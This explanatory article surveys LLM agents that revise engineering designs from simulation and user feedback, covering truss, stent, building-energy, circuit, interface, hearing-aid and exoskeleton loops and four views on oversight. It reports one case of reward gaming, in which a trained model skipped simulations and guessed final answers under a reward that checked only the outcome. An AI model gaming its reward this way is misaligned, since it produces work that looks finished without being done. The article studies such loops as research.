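# Closed-loop LLM agents that refine designs from performance feedback: how they work and what oversight and traceability they need

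## What a closed design loop is

A closed design loop is a cycle in which an agent proposes a design, an evaluation produces feedback on it, and the agent uses that feedback in its next proposal. Engineers have long worked in roughly this way: they draw a bracket, calculate or test how it carries its load, and redraw it. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models (LLMs) propose the designs. An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The design may be a roof truss, a drug dose or a web page layout, and the feedback may come from a simulation, a laboratory measurement or the product's users. The term "closed loop" comes from control engineering, where a closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, measures the effect of its own action and corrects for it. Asking a chatbot for a bracket and building its first answer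 is not a closed loop, because no feedback is used to revise the design.

An LLM by itself only produces text. To run a simulation or open a results file, it needs software that carries out the requests it writes and returns the outcome. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In a design loop, the agent is the LLM together with the tools it can call and the record of the session it works from. The LLM is usually a frozen model, meaning that its internal parameters do not change during use, so it can carry information from one round to the next only through text from the record that is still in its input.

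### The parts of a loop

*Large Language Model Agent as a Mechanical Designer* (Jadhav and Barati Farimani, 2024) describes a loop small enough to show all the parts. It designs flat trusses, which are frames of straight bars joined at their ends. The supports, the loads and the list of available bar sizes stay fixed. The agent chooses where to put extra joints, which joints to connect and how thick to make each bar. These are the *design parameters*, the values the agent may change.

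The *evaluator* is whatever produces feedback on a design. For the trusses, it is a simulation that returns the stress in every bar and the total mass; in other loops, it can be a laboratory test, a user's rating or another model. The *objective* is the quantity the loop is meant to raise or lower, such as the highest stress in any bar in one of the truss tasks. A *limit* is a condition that a design must meet regardless of its objective value, such as a maximum mass. If a design breaks a limit, the truss software next prompts the LLM to repair the violation. It prompts the LLM to lower the stress further only when the design meets every limit.

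The repair step fits in one line of mathematics. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a loop for structures that must satisfy building codes, and writes it as

θₖ₊₁ = LLM(P(θₖ, Vₖ)),

where θₖ stands for the design parameters in round k, Vₖ for the list of violations that the simulation and the code check found, and P for the prompt that presents both to the LLM.

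Evaluations take time or money, so every loop has a *budget* of them. The truss agent had at most 25 rounds. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) allowed 15 simulations for redesigning a magnesium stent, including the simulation of the starting design. They count designs that fail to build or solve against the budget, so that no method gains by proposing designs that break the software. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) describe a loop for computer-aided design (CAD) in which a controller separate from the agent runs the simulation once per submission, for up to ten submissions, which makes the simulations easy to count.

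The *session history* is the record of earlier designs and results that the agent sees. In the truss loop, it is a ranked list with the designs that meet all limits at the top. The *stopping rule* ends the session when the budget runs out or when the agent judges that further changes would gain too little. Leaving that judgement to the agent can lead to worse designs. When Jadhav and Barati Farimani loosened the stress limit, the agent still met it, but its final designs were somewhat worse on average and varied more. They attributed this to the model stopping once it was comfortably inside the limit.

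A person chooses all of these parts before the first round, and the choices can matter as much as the LLM. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, tested this on loops that improve software. They ran the same optimiser on two prediction tasks that human competitors had also attempted, starting from a program with either one function or several. On one task, the best of five runs beat 86.6% of the human entries when starting from several functions and 72.7% when starting from one. On the other task, the single-function start did better, beating 75.6% of entries against 54.6%. Five runs are few, and the average accuracies on the first task were almost identical, so the gap there comes from the best run. Still, a report that gives only the final design and its score omits choices that helped to produce it, and Nie and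 colleagues found that earlier work rarely stated them.

### Simulations and classical optimisers

The evaluator in the truss, stent and CAD loops is a finite-element simulation. It divides a part into a mesh of small, simple pieces, sets up approximate equations for each piece, and solves them together as one large system, as IEEE's *Finite Element Analysis* explains. The solution estimates how the whole part bends, heats up or vibrates. A finer mesh usually brings the estimate closer to the exact solution of the equations but takes more computation. Refining the mesh cannot correct a wrong assumption about the loads, the supports or the material, and The Open University's *Introduction to finite element analysis* stresses that every such model is approximate and depends on the user's inputs. Where a full simulation takes too long, engineers often use a reduced model, a faster simulation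 that leaves out part of the physics, so that the loop can try many designs.

Choosing the next design from past results is much older than LLMs. Bayesian optimisation, a classical method for slow or expensive tests, starts by testing a handful of designs and fitting a statistical model to their scores. The model predicts the score of any untried design, with a margin of uncertainty. A second formula uses both to estimate how useful it would be to test that design, and the estimate tends to be high where the predicted score is good or the uncertainty is large. The method tests the design with the highest estimate, refits the model and repeats. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018), the method is usually used with up to about 20 parameters and a few hundred tests. With far more parameters than tests, the model has too little data to predict scores well.

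Unlike the classical method, an LLM starts with general knowledge of physics and can read a written specification. The two can also work together. For example, the agent in *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) can call Bayesian optimisation and a finite-element solver as tools.

### Three rounds on a beam

A cantilever is a beam with one end fixed in a wall. Suppose one is 0.5 m long and 30 mm wide and carries 1,000 N at its free end, roughly the weight of a 100 kg person. The only design parameter is the height h. The objective is to minimize the cross-section, and therefore the material used. The stress limit is 150 megapascals (MPa), and the budget is three evaluations.

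This evaluator needs no mesh, because a formula will do. The load F at distance L from the wall produces its greatest bending moment, FL, at the wall. MIT OpenCourseWare's *M5 Simple Beam Theory (continued)* gives the size of the stress in a bent beam as Mz/I, where M is the moment, z the distance from mid-height and I a measure of how the shape of the cross-section resists bending. For a rectangle of width b, I = bh³/12. The stress peaks at the top and bottom edges, where z = h/2, and substitution gives

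greatest stress = 6FL/(bh²).

| Round | Height | Greatest stress | Cross-section | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 mm | 250 MPa | 600 mm² | no |
| 2 | 30 mm | 111 MPa | 900 mm² | yes |
| 3 | 26 mm | 148 MPa | 780 mm² | yes |

The beam of round 1 uses the least material, but it is not valid because it exceeds the stress limit by two thirds. Stress is inversely proportional to the square of the height, and a height of 30 mm brings it well below the limit. In round 3 the agent uses up most of that margin and reaches 780 mm², the least material of any valid design it tried. The lowest height that meets the limit is 25.8 mm, which would save less than 1% more. An engineer could find that height directly by rearranging the formula. Loops become useful when the evaluator is a simulation that takes several hours and can't be solved this way.

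This loop doesn't calculate how far the beam bends. DoITPoMS's *Beam deflection during cantilever bending* shows that the tip of an end-loaded cantilever moves by FL³/(3EI), where E is the stiffness of the material. For aluminium, E is about 70 gigapascals, so the winning beam sags by about 13.5 mm. A user who can allow at most 10 mm of deflection would have to reject it.

The same user would have accepted the round 2 beam, which bends by 8.8 mm but which the loop passed over as wasteful. More rounds would have made the result slightly worse, moving the design towards 25.8 mm and a sag of 13.8 mm. The scores do not reflect this problem because the stress formula has no term for stiffness. The evaluator returns 148 MPa for both aluminium and steel, although a steel beam of this size would be about three times as stiff and would bend by less than 5 mm.

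Adding another limit would fix this, and a height of about 28.8 mm would then satisfy both. But somebody has to think of that limit beforehand. Son and colleagues did so in one test case, an off-road vehicle frame, where they limited the stress in the tubes and also limited movement at the driver's helmet to 25 mm.

The 26 mm beam passes verification, which checks that a design meets its written requirements. It fails validation, which checks that the design does what its users need under real conditions, because the list of requirements was incomplete. This differs from reward hacking, which means improving the measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure, because the beam's cross-section really did shrink.

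### Before and after release

The beam loop ends before anyone uses the beam, so people can inspect the finished design, test a sample and reject it. Other loops keep adjusting a product while people use it. For example, an agent might retune the heating controller of an occupied office every week, using temperature readings and complaints. Each new setting is a new design, and it may affect the occupants before any engineer has reviewed it. Freezing the LLM does not solve this problem, because the agent still changes the settings, and a test report covers only the settings in use during the test.

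Regulators already treat changes made after a product's release separately. For medical devices that contain AI software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers them in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer describes its intended changes in advance and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, can make them without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems before they reach the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). One of its recitals gives systems that continue to "learn" after they reach the market as a reason for monitoring products there (AI Act Explorer). These rules concern products that are or contain AI systems, not products that an agent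 merely designed, such as an aluminium beam.

### A short history

The first of these loops worked on text. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single LLM write a draft, criticise it and revise it for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and criticisms kept in the prompt. They used no outside evaluator. This was a weakness in mathematics, where ChatGPT found nothing wrong in 94% of cases and the results hardly improved until an external source could flag wrong answers. Later that year, in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) moved the scoring out of the model. Their prompt listed earlier solutions with their scores, the LLM proposed new ones, and a program scored those and added them to the list. The method solved small problems but did worse on larger ones. On round trips through 50 points, GPT-4's routes were on average 11%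 longer than the best possible, against 9.8% for a simple hand-written rule. In 2024 Jadhav and Barati Farimani connected an LLM to a finite-element program, so the feedback was an estimate of physical behaviour. The LLMs in these studies are long out of date, but the loops of 2026 have much the same parts.

### Four views on oversight

People who find such loops useful disagree about how to oversee them. Some want software to test every design against every written requirement and block any that fail. Others want a qualified person to approve each design before anyone relies on it, because only people can be held accountable for a decision, a point Willison makes about agents in general. A third group would permit only deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, so that anyone can reproduce a decision. A fourth would match the evidence required to the risk,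 asking for little when a bad design would waste some plastic and a great deal when it could injure someone.

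## How an agent turns simulation results into the next design

How closely people need to watch a loop depends partly on how the agent uses simulation results. It may work out from them what to change, or it may mostly apply general engineering knowledge and produce much the same designs whatever the results are. The magnesium stent study that Starostina and colleagues released in November 2026 records one loop in enough detail to follow it round by round, and it includes a test of which of these the agent was doing.

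### The stent and its parameters

A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. This one is made of magnesium and has five rings of zigzag struts, with eight links between the rings. A doctor places it in the vessel on a balloon and inflates the balloon, which bends the struts open at the 60 turns of the zigzag, called crowns, where the metal deforms most. Magnesium dissolves in the body over time, but it is less ductile than the metals of permanent stents, so whether the stent expands without damage depends largely on the strain in the crowns (how far the metal stretches relative to its size).

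The agent has to lower the 90th percentile of the strains in the stent's 60 crowns, which is 0.1604 for the original design. Only six crowns lie above that value. A new design must stay as wide inside after expansion as the original, shorten no more, use no more metal and follow rules that keep it buildable. Simulating the full deployment takes 17 to 39 hours, so the loop uses a reduced model that leaves out squeezing the stent onto the balloon and runs in about two hours on one processor core. The agent can use 14 of the 15 allowed simulations for new designs.

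The LLM, GPT-6 Astra, can set about 1,650 design parameters. A few apply to the whole stent, such as the width of the struts and the length of the legs (the straight stretches between crowns). Each crown can also have its own width and up to six smooth bumps on its edges. The LLM chooses each bump's edge, position, width and height, and these bump settings account for 1,440 of the parameters.

### One round

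The session's first message describes the part, the parameters and their ranges, the simulation, the objective and the limits. It also lists the original design's results for each crown, identified by its ring and its angle around the tube. The design files use the same names, so the agent can match a high strain in the table to that crown's parameters.

The table summarizes the full results, which give values for every mesh point at every saved time. The full results are in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run its own Python programs. Before its first proposal, the agent ran five such programs and looked at one image. It then wrote each design as a short text file listing only the values that differ from the shared settings. A design must pass a check before the agent can submit it. The check applies the building rules, constructs the solid in CAD software and reports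 its volume, and running it doesn't count as a submission.

The agent submits one to three designs at a time. With each, it has to give its reasons and predict the objective, the inner diameter, the shortening and the most strained crowns. Software that the agent can't alter then builds the design, divides it into a mesh of about 37,000 elements, simulates the expansion and scores the result. In the first round the agent tried three different ideas:

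| Idea | Predicted score | Simulated score | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer legs, slightly thinner struts | 0.146 | 0.136 | inner diameter |
| Wider crown tips, shorter legs | 0.148 | 0.167 | shortening |
| Bumps that move metal to where the crowns bend most | 0.141 | 0.121 | shortening |

The reply listed every prediction with its outcome, the limits that were broken, and the new strains next to the old ones. The design with bumps had cut the score by 24%, but it shortened by 1.44 mm, over the 1.36 mm limit. The long-legged design shortened by only 1.15 mm, but it sprang back too far when the balloon deflated and ended up too narrow. In the following rounds the agent kept the bumps and lengthened the legs, by 13% and later by 21%. The best design shortens by 1.20 mm and is 0.003 mm wider inside than the minimum.

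### What the run achieved

That design, the agent's thirteenth, scored 0.1085, which is 32% below the original, and met every limit. Nearly identical designs can score differently because each gets a new mesh. To measure this effect, Starostina and colleagues rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner. The scores changed by 0.003 at most, far less than the gain of 0.052. The run took 35 hours, and the model calls cost $19.44, mostly for re-reading the growing conversation. In a fuller simulation, an earlier design by the same agent still beat the original, but by a smaller margin of 14%.

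Three quarters of the gain came in the first round, from the design with bumps. This figure depends on a looser shortening limit of 1.53 mm. The researchers use that limit to compare methods because a rebuild alone can change the shortening by more than the stricter limit's tolerance. The agent saw only whether its designs met the stricter limit. Under that limit it had no valid improvement after one round, and part of its later work was bringing the design within the limit.

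From the tenth design on, the agent set about 1,200 of the 1,650 parameters, but mostly by giving whole families of crowns the same shape. If each shape is written down once, each of these designs can be described with 27 to 40 values. A classical optimiser could work with a list of such values if somebody supplied it, but here the agent chose the shapes itself, starting from one simulation of the original stent.

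The agent's score predictions became more accurate during the run. They were off by 0.010 to 0.020 in the first round and by at most 0.0035 from the fourth round on, which is within the noise from rebuilding a design. Every prediction after the first round was too optimistic.

### Prior knowledge and simulation results

In pilot sessions before the main run, the researchers asked the LLM for a design in a single call, without tools. It proposed struts of uniform width, without the narrowed tips of the original, which lowered the score by 7.5%. They then varied the request, calling the LLM once for each version. Without the crown-by-crown table, it proposed the same kind of change, about half as large. When given all the numbers but not told that they described a stent, it moved one of the links, which brought no gain and made the part shorten 66% more. So the first idea came from what the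 LLM had learned in training, and when it couldn't apply that knowledge, it chose a poor change from the numbers alone.

The shuffled-results test examines the agent's later moves. The researchers restarted the recorded run after a chosen round and let the agent propose its next designs, giving it the real results in some continuations and shuffled results in others. To shuffle the results, they swapped strains between crowns of the same kind, in both the table and the detailed files, so the data looked plausible but showed the worst crowns in the wrong places. An agent that relied only on prior knowledge would respond to both versions the same way.

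After the first round, the agent's predictions mostly followed the results it was given, even when those results had been shuffled. Over six designs based on shuffled results, it named 18 crowns that it expected to be the most strained. Fourteen were among the five worst in the false table, and only one was among the true worst five. With real results, 12 of 18 were among the true worst five. The designs themselves couldn't yet show a difference, because they responded to problems that shuffling leaves unchanged, such as the broken shortening limit.

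The researchers also restarted the run just before the best design, when the agent was correcting individual crowns. Both continuations with real results targeted crowns that were highly strained, while neither continuation with shuffled results did. However, the agent given shuffled results reinforced the design mainly by changing shared settings, such as leg length, rather than the crowns that the false table marked as worst. The test can't show why.

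The test establishes that the agent reads the table and that some of its detailed changes follow from it, but the evidence is thin. There were only eight continuations, two for each version at each restart, and each lasted one round. Nobody simulated the resulting designs, so the test can't show how much the crown-by-crown results improve the score. They probably improved it little at the later restart, since the last two rounds of the main run moved no crown edge by more than 0.04 mm, too little to change the score by more than the noise. The big gain of the first round came before either restart, so the test doesn't cover it.

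### Comparison with other optimisers

Tosca is a commercial program that improves a part by moving the surface points of its mesh a little after each simulation. On the stent it could move about 17,600 points, but it can't make coordinated changes to proportions, such as lengthening the legs. Starting from the original design, with 15 simulations to use, it lowered the score by 10% at the third and then drifted. When it started from the uniform struts the LLM had proposed in a single call, its final score was 20% below the original design's.

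Starostina and colleagues concede that the problem does not favour Tosca. The program optimised peak stress as a stand-in for the strain score, and of the limits on performance and material, it was given only the one on metal volume. Two set-ups closer to the agent's task failed to beat the original design in the simulations they ran, but the researchers accept that an expert might well get better results from the program. They also ran two smaller problems. The first is an example bundled with Tosca, where the aim is to lower the peak stress at the edge of a hole in a plate. The second is a single crown that every method describes with the same four parameters.

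| Problem | Parameters | New designs per run | Reduction by other methods | Reduction by LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single crown | 4 | 12 | Bayesian optimisation: 8.6–15.4% | 10.1–22.3% in nine complete sessions |
| Plate with a hole | up to 26 | 14 | Tosca: 36%; Bayesian optimisation on two parameters: 27% | 27–47% in twelve runs |
| Stent | about 1,650 | 14 | Tosca: 10% from the original design | 32% in one run |

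On the plate, four LLMs ran three times each, and nine of the twelve runs beat Tosca. The results depended on both the choice of LLM and chance. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 46 to 47% every time, while Mistral Large 4 ranged from 27 to 39%, from well below Tosca to just above it. A person had to simplify the problem for Bayesian optimisation, leaving only the two parameters that set the hole's width and height, so the best shape it could find was an ellipse.

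The single crown removes that handicap, and Bayesian optimisation is competitive there, with a median of 10.2% over five runs. The nine LLM sessions in the table look better, but the table omits ten others that ended early, mostly because they reached a spending cap, and none of those exceeded 6.2%. Before running the classical methods, the researchers defined a lead as beating the median Bayesian run in at least two of three sessions. Of the six LLMs, only Kimi K3.1 Pro did this, although GPT-6 Astra and one other could not qualify because they had only one session each.

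It is unknown how much the stent results vary between runs, because GPT-6 Astra went through the finished loop only once. The pilot sessions ended with a 26% reduction, but they don't count as a repeat of the same experiment because the researchers were still adding parameters between sessions.

### Repeated runs on a building

*AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026) used simulations that needed less computation, which allowed more repeats. Its agent chose the energy equipment for an office building in Naples, including solar panels, a battery and a heat pump. Each simulation covers a year of operation, hour by hour. The objective is to minimize the cost of buying, running and replacing the equipment over 25 years, in today's money. After each simulation, a script keeps the new design if it meets the building's whole demand at a lower cost than the best design so far. Otherwise,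 the script restores the earlier design.

Three Claude models had ten runs each, with 50 simulations per run:

| Method | Runs that came within 1% of the best design | Median simulations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 18 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 20.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 27.5 |
| Evolution strategy (up to 300 simulations) | 5 of 10 | 192 |

The evolution strategy is a classical method that changes a few parameters at random and keeps the changes that work. It followed the same keep-or-restore rule as the agent and also made one to three changes at a time, so the agent's lead came from its choice of changes. The agent received a breakdown of the costs and could adjust related items together, such as the solar panels and their inverter, while the evolution strategy received only the total. A form of Bayesian optimisation never came within 1% in ten runs of 300 simulations.

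The practical gain was small. The agent's best design costs about €8,000 less over 25 years than the evolution strategy's best design, out of a total of €3.5 million, and Buonanno and colleagues note that the uncertainty in their assumptions is larger than this difference. The agent also did not save money on computing, because a simulation took only about seven seconds, while each agent run cost between $0.63 and $2.26 in model calls.

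The two Sonnet runs that fell short show how such a loop gets stuck. Early on, when the design had no other source of heat, the agent concluded that the design needed a large heat pump. It never retested that conclusion after adding other sources, and because the script always restores the cheaper design, only the agent could have done so. The mistake added €136,000, nearly 4%, to the cost.

### Training a model to revise geometry

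The LLMs in these studies are general-purpose models with no special training for the loop. *Tool-Augmented Agent for Closed-loop Optimization, Simulation, and Modeling Orchestration* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes COSMO-Agent, a small LLM trained for the loop with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, and training adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In each task, the agent picks dimensions and a material for a common mechanical part, such as a flange or bracket, runs a finite-element simulation, and revises the part until it meets limits on displacement, stress and cost. The agent has no objective beyond these limits, so it can stop once it finds an acceptable part.

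COSMO-Agent's model met all three limits in 26.0% of 200 test tasks before training and 74.5% after. The trained model also met them in 75% of 100 tasks with types of part it had not trained on. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model from 2025, met the limits in 67.5% of the test tasks but only 57% of the tasks with unfamiliar parts. Software could read just 60% of its final answers on those parts, and nearly all the readable ones met the limits, so most of COSMO-Agent's lead there reflects the format of the answers.

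The success rate depended heavily on what the reward measured. In the successful version, software read the log of each session and scored the last design with a complete set of simulation results: 0.2 for meeting one limit, 0.5 for two and 1 for all three. A session without complete results earned nothing for the limits. Deng and colleagues also tried a reward that ignored the log and simulated only the final answer. The success rate fell to 36.0%, and the average number of tool calls fell from 6.7 to 2.6. In the logs, the model tended to skip the simulations and guess. A lucky guess earned as much as a design worked out from feedback, so training gave the model little reason to use simulation feedback.

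### Set-up choices

Nie and colleagues varied the starting program, how much of each trace the LLM sees, and how many trials it sees before each revision. A trace is the step-by-step record of one trial. The effect of the starting program differed between two prediction tasks. None of their tasks involves a physical design, but anyone building a design loop has to make the same choices.

One study varied the length of the trace and the number of trials that an LLM sees before each revision. To test trace length, the study had an LLM improve programs that play eight Atari games, revising them either after every move or after a longer stretch of play. The longer stretch did better in four games, including Space Invaders, where a move can affect the score much later. Revising after every move did better in the other four. To test the number of trials, the study had an LLM improve the instructions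 for answering eight sets of reasoning questions, and showed it one, three or five worked examples per revision. One example was best for three sets, three examples for another three, and five for the remaining two.

They then varied all three choices together on an agent's harness, the software around an LLM that decides what it sees and which tools it can call. Across 18 combinations, the finished harness solved between 5 and 12 of 15 test tasks. The best combination started from a single file and showed the LLM half of each trace from five trials at a time. On a second set of 15 tasks, its harness solved 4, while the harness from a different combination solved 6. With so few tasks, a difference of one or two means little, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a range from 5 to 12.

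More trials and longer traces compete for the same space in the LLM's input. Nie and colleagues write the length of that input as

C ≈ c_code + B(c_task + c_step L),

where B is the number of trials and L the number of steps shown from each. The other terms are lengths of text: c_code for the program under revision, c_task for the fixed description of a trial and c_step for one step. If C is fixed, showing more trials means showing fewer steps of each. On one set of command-line tasks, the best results came when L was about two thirds of c_task/c_step, so that the steps of a trial took up about two thirds as much text as its description. They applied the same fraction to a set of software engineering tasks, where it gave 51 steps instead of 8. The resulting scores were within 0.008 of the best of three tested settings at each of five input lengths. A rule tuned on the software engineering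 tasks transferred less well in the other direction. At one input length it led to a score of 0.441, when another setting reached 0.626.

The stent loop avoids part of this trade-off because the agent gets a short table and can look up anything else with its own programs. But its starting point could matter a great deal. Tosca gained 10% when it started from the original stent and 14% when it started from the LLM's design with uniform struts, which also left it room within the limits.

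Developers also choose how freely the agent may act. *HALO* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed workflow, in which the LLM only fills in a structured description of a design, with an agent that writes and runs its own simulation code. The 52 tasks concern nanophotonic devices, which control light with structures smaller than its wavelength. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the code-writing agent succeeded in 80% of tasks and the fixed workflow in 69%, averaged over three types of task. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent succeeded in 32% and the fixed workflow in 50%. The fixed workflow always succeeded more often for the same amount of text processed. Software errors, such as faulty code or missing files, accounted for 50 of the code-writing agent's 115 failures and none of the fixed workflow's 100.

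Zhang and colleagues also tried showing the agent records of earlier failed runs. They took 16 tasks that the agent had solved only after two or more rounds and gave it the three most similar failures from the archive, which could include failures on the same task. With these records, the agent solved ten of the tasks in the first round, and the average fell from 2.4 rounds to 1.4. Some of this improvement may be chance, because they had picked tasks on which one earlier run was slow, and a second run without the records might also have been faster.

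### When a classical optimiser or a hybrid is the better choice

If engineers can write the whole problem as equations of a suitable form, an exact solver can find the best design and prove that it is the best. Buonanno and colleagues say that exact optimisation offers this guarantee in their own subject, and the agent doesn't, when linear relationships and whole-number choices can describe both the equipment and its operation. A classical method is also the natural choice when running hundreds of simulations costs less than the model calls.

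When simulations are slow and there are only a few parameters, the single-crown case suggests that Bayesian optimisation is a reasonable default. An LLM may find a better design, but its result depends more on the model and the run. With many parameters, the choice depends on whether the simulation software can supply gradients, which measure how the objective responds to a small change in each parameter. Adjoint analysis, an established technique, computes all of them in roughly the time of one extra simulation, however many parameters there are. Starostina and colleagues point out that no off-the-shelf version covers a problem like theirs, in which the metal deforms permanently, the stent touches the balloon and every design gets a new mesh. The case for an agent is strongest when simulations are slow, there are many parameters and gradients are unavailable.

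Even then, an agent need not do all the work. In the stent example, the LLM changed the proportions in a single call, and Tosca then refined the shape numerically. Starostina and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in which a hybrid approach performed best. In one, on tuning the settings of machine-learning programs, classical optimisers beat an LLM searching alone, and an LLM given the internal state of a classical optimiser beat both. In the other, on fitting engineering simulators to data, the LLM's early lead had disappeared by about the fifteenth evaluation, and the best approach was to use the LLM to find a starting point and then switch to a classical method.

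*AUTOSIZER* (Yu, Torbunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate hybrid for circuit design. Classical optimisers search numerically for the transistor sizes, while the LLM reads a text version of the circuit diagram, decides which sizes matter and how far each may vary, and picks the optimiser. One amplifier had four transistor widths with nine possible values each, giving 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations. The LLM fixed one width and kept four or five values for each of the others, which left 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 combinations. If the search stalls, or the best designs cluster at the edge of a range, the LLM widens the ranges and starts another search.

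With up to 300 simulations per attempt, this system met the specifications in every attempt on 24 circuits. Bayesian optimisation alone succeeded in 80% of attempts on the easy circuits and 50% on the hard ones. Genetic search, another classical method, succeeded in 93% on the easy circuits, about the same as the earlier LLM agents that Yu and colleagues tested. They also ran trials on five circuits to see which parts of the hybrid system gave it its advantage. When they fixed the optimiser in advance, or prevented the LLM from revising its ranges, the success rate fell from 100% to 50%. When they removed the LLM's analysis of the circuit but still let it narrow the ranges, the rate was 73%, and removing the initial narrowing as well raised it to 87%. An LLM that narrows the search without first analysing the circuit can exclude good designs before the optimiser starts.

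## How a loop learns from users and physical tests

The loops described so far learn from simulations, which give almost the same result each time they run the same design. People's ratings are noisier, because someone who tries the same hearing-aid setting twice may rate it differently. Each test also takes a person's time, so running hundreds of tests is usually impractical. Preferences shift as people tire, get used to a device or start doing something else. People also often give feedback in words, such as "too strong", which the loop has to turn into a new value for one of its parameters.

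One exchange is often not enough to find out what somebody wants. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested this on the start times of ten schools, with LLMs playing principals, parents and other people affected. Each LLM scored schedules with a hidden formula, but described its wishes in everyday language to an agent that could run an optimiser. The agent found the schedule its partner liked best 65% of the time over a whole conversation, but only 17% of the time in a single exchange, even though the partner then tried to mention everything relevant at once. Each formula stayed the same throughout, so these figures cover wishes that come out gradually but not wishes that change.

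### Sharing the choice with a designer

Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, built a loop for people who design web apps. It has five design parameters, such as icon size and text size, and two objectives, such as how fast and how accurately users work. The objectives conflict, so the loop looks for a set of best compromises, known as the Pareto front: designs that nobody can improve on one objective without losing on the other. It works in four steps:

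1. The designer tests five starting designs.
2. Bayesian optimisation, with a separate statistical model for each objective, proposes eight candidates that look promising and differ from one another.
3. An LLM receives the eight candidates with their predicted scores and uncertainties, all earlier results, and the designer's request, such as a wish for speed over accuracy. It picks one candidate and gives a reason.
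4. The designer tests that candidate, or first adjusts it with sliders. The result goes into the statistical models, and the loop returns to step 2.

The LLM can't invent parameter values, because it only chooses from a list, but a precise request fails when none of the eight candidates satisfies it. Some participants noticed this and switched to broader requests, which worked better. Of the 187 requests in the two user studies, 170 described a result the designer wanted, and only 31 mentioned a parameter.

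The 18 participants in the first study had experience in interface design or software. Each spent up to 20 minutes with each of three systems: the cooperative system, the sliders alone, and Bayesian optimisation alone, which allowed no adjustments. In the second study, another 12 people compared the cooperative system with an earlier one, in which designers mark off ranges that the optimiser should avoid. The table shows how the cooperative system did against each alternative.

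| Alternative | Participants | Quality of designs | Sense of control | Mental load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders alone | 18 | no significant difference | no significant difference | not measured |
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 18 | worse | higher | not measured |
| Marking off ranges | 12 | no significant difference | lower | lower |

So the designers gained influence but ended up with somewhat worse designs than the optimiser found by itself. Niwa and colleagues attribute this to the LLM, which may pass over the candidate with the best estimate when another fits the request better. Most participants still preferred the cooperative system (12 of 18 in the first study and 8 of 12 in the second). The LLM's explanations didn't measurably increase trust, and some participants doubted that the system was following their requests at all. When they marked off ranges, by contrast, they could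 see on the screen what they had excluded.

To save time, the researchers replaced tests of the apps on real users with formulas plus random noise. The studies therefore measure what it is like to design with such a system, but they can't show how well it would work with real users, whose reactions may be far less regular than a smooth formula with a single peak.

### Settings for devices that people wear

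When a loop adjusts a device on someone's body, the limits on the device's settings matter as much as what the loop learns. *Context-Adaptive Hearing Aid Fitting Advisor through Multi-turn Multimodal LLM Conversation* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an adviser for hearing aids, which audiologists typically set once in a clinic. A small neural network classifies the surrounding sound as conversation, noise or quiet. Four LLM agents then combine this classification with the wearer's hearing test, sort the complaint into one of six types, ask questions until they can fill in a template of adjustments, and check the result for safety. The template, which lists the allowed values for each field, and the safety check are meant to limit the settings.

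The evaluation used 130 scripted sessions in which one LLM played the wearer and another graded the advice. No one with hearing loss took part. The grader gave an average of 4.25 out of 5 for clinical safety and 3.07 for tailoring the advice to the wearer. The score for compliance with the template was 0.73 out of 1, so about a quarter of the required fields were empty or broke a rule. Two licensed audiologists had worked out the right adjustment for every session, but Ding and colleagues don't report how often the adviser agreed with them. The sound classifier was right 91.2% of the time, and without its input the average conversation grew from 6.7 to 9.4 turns. A simulated wearer can't listen to the new setting, so nobody will know whether the advice helps people hear until real wearers try it. A study with ten adults was still awaiting ethics approval.

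In the Carnegie Mellon thesis *User Intent-Driven and Context-Aware Personalization for Assistive Exoskeletons*, Wagh (2026) tested a loop on people wearing a motorised frame that helps their hips as they walk. The loop adjusts the strength of the help from 0 to 30% of the turning force that the wearer's own hips produce, with a cap of 10 newton-metres. It also adjusts the delay before the help arrives in each stride, from 0 to 0.3 seconds.

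The wearer says what feels wrong, and software transcribes the speech. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, receives the transcript, a picture from the wearer's smart glasses and a measurement of how far the body is leaning. It selects which parameter to change and in which direction, and describes the situation, such as a steep ramp. A separate learning method, called a contextual bandit, predicts the wearer's rating in that situation for each value in the requested direction, adds a bonus for values it has rarely tried, and picks the value with the highest total. The wearer rates the change from 1 to 7, and a rating below 5 prompts another request.

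Problems with two simpler versions led to this division of labour. In the first, the vision-language model chose the values itself, but in 13.8% of interactions it correctly identified what to change and then left the settings as they were. In the second, it also received the wearer's best-rated earlier settings, but it stayed close to them and explored little.

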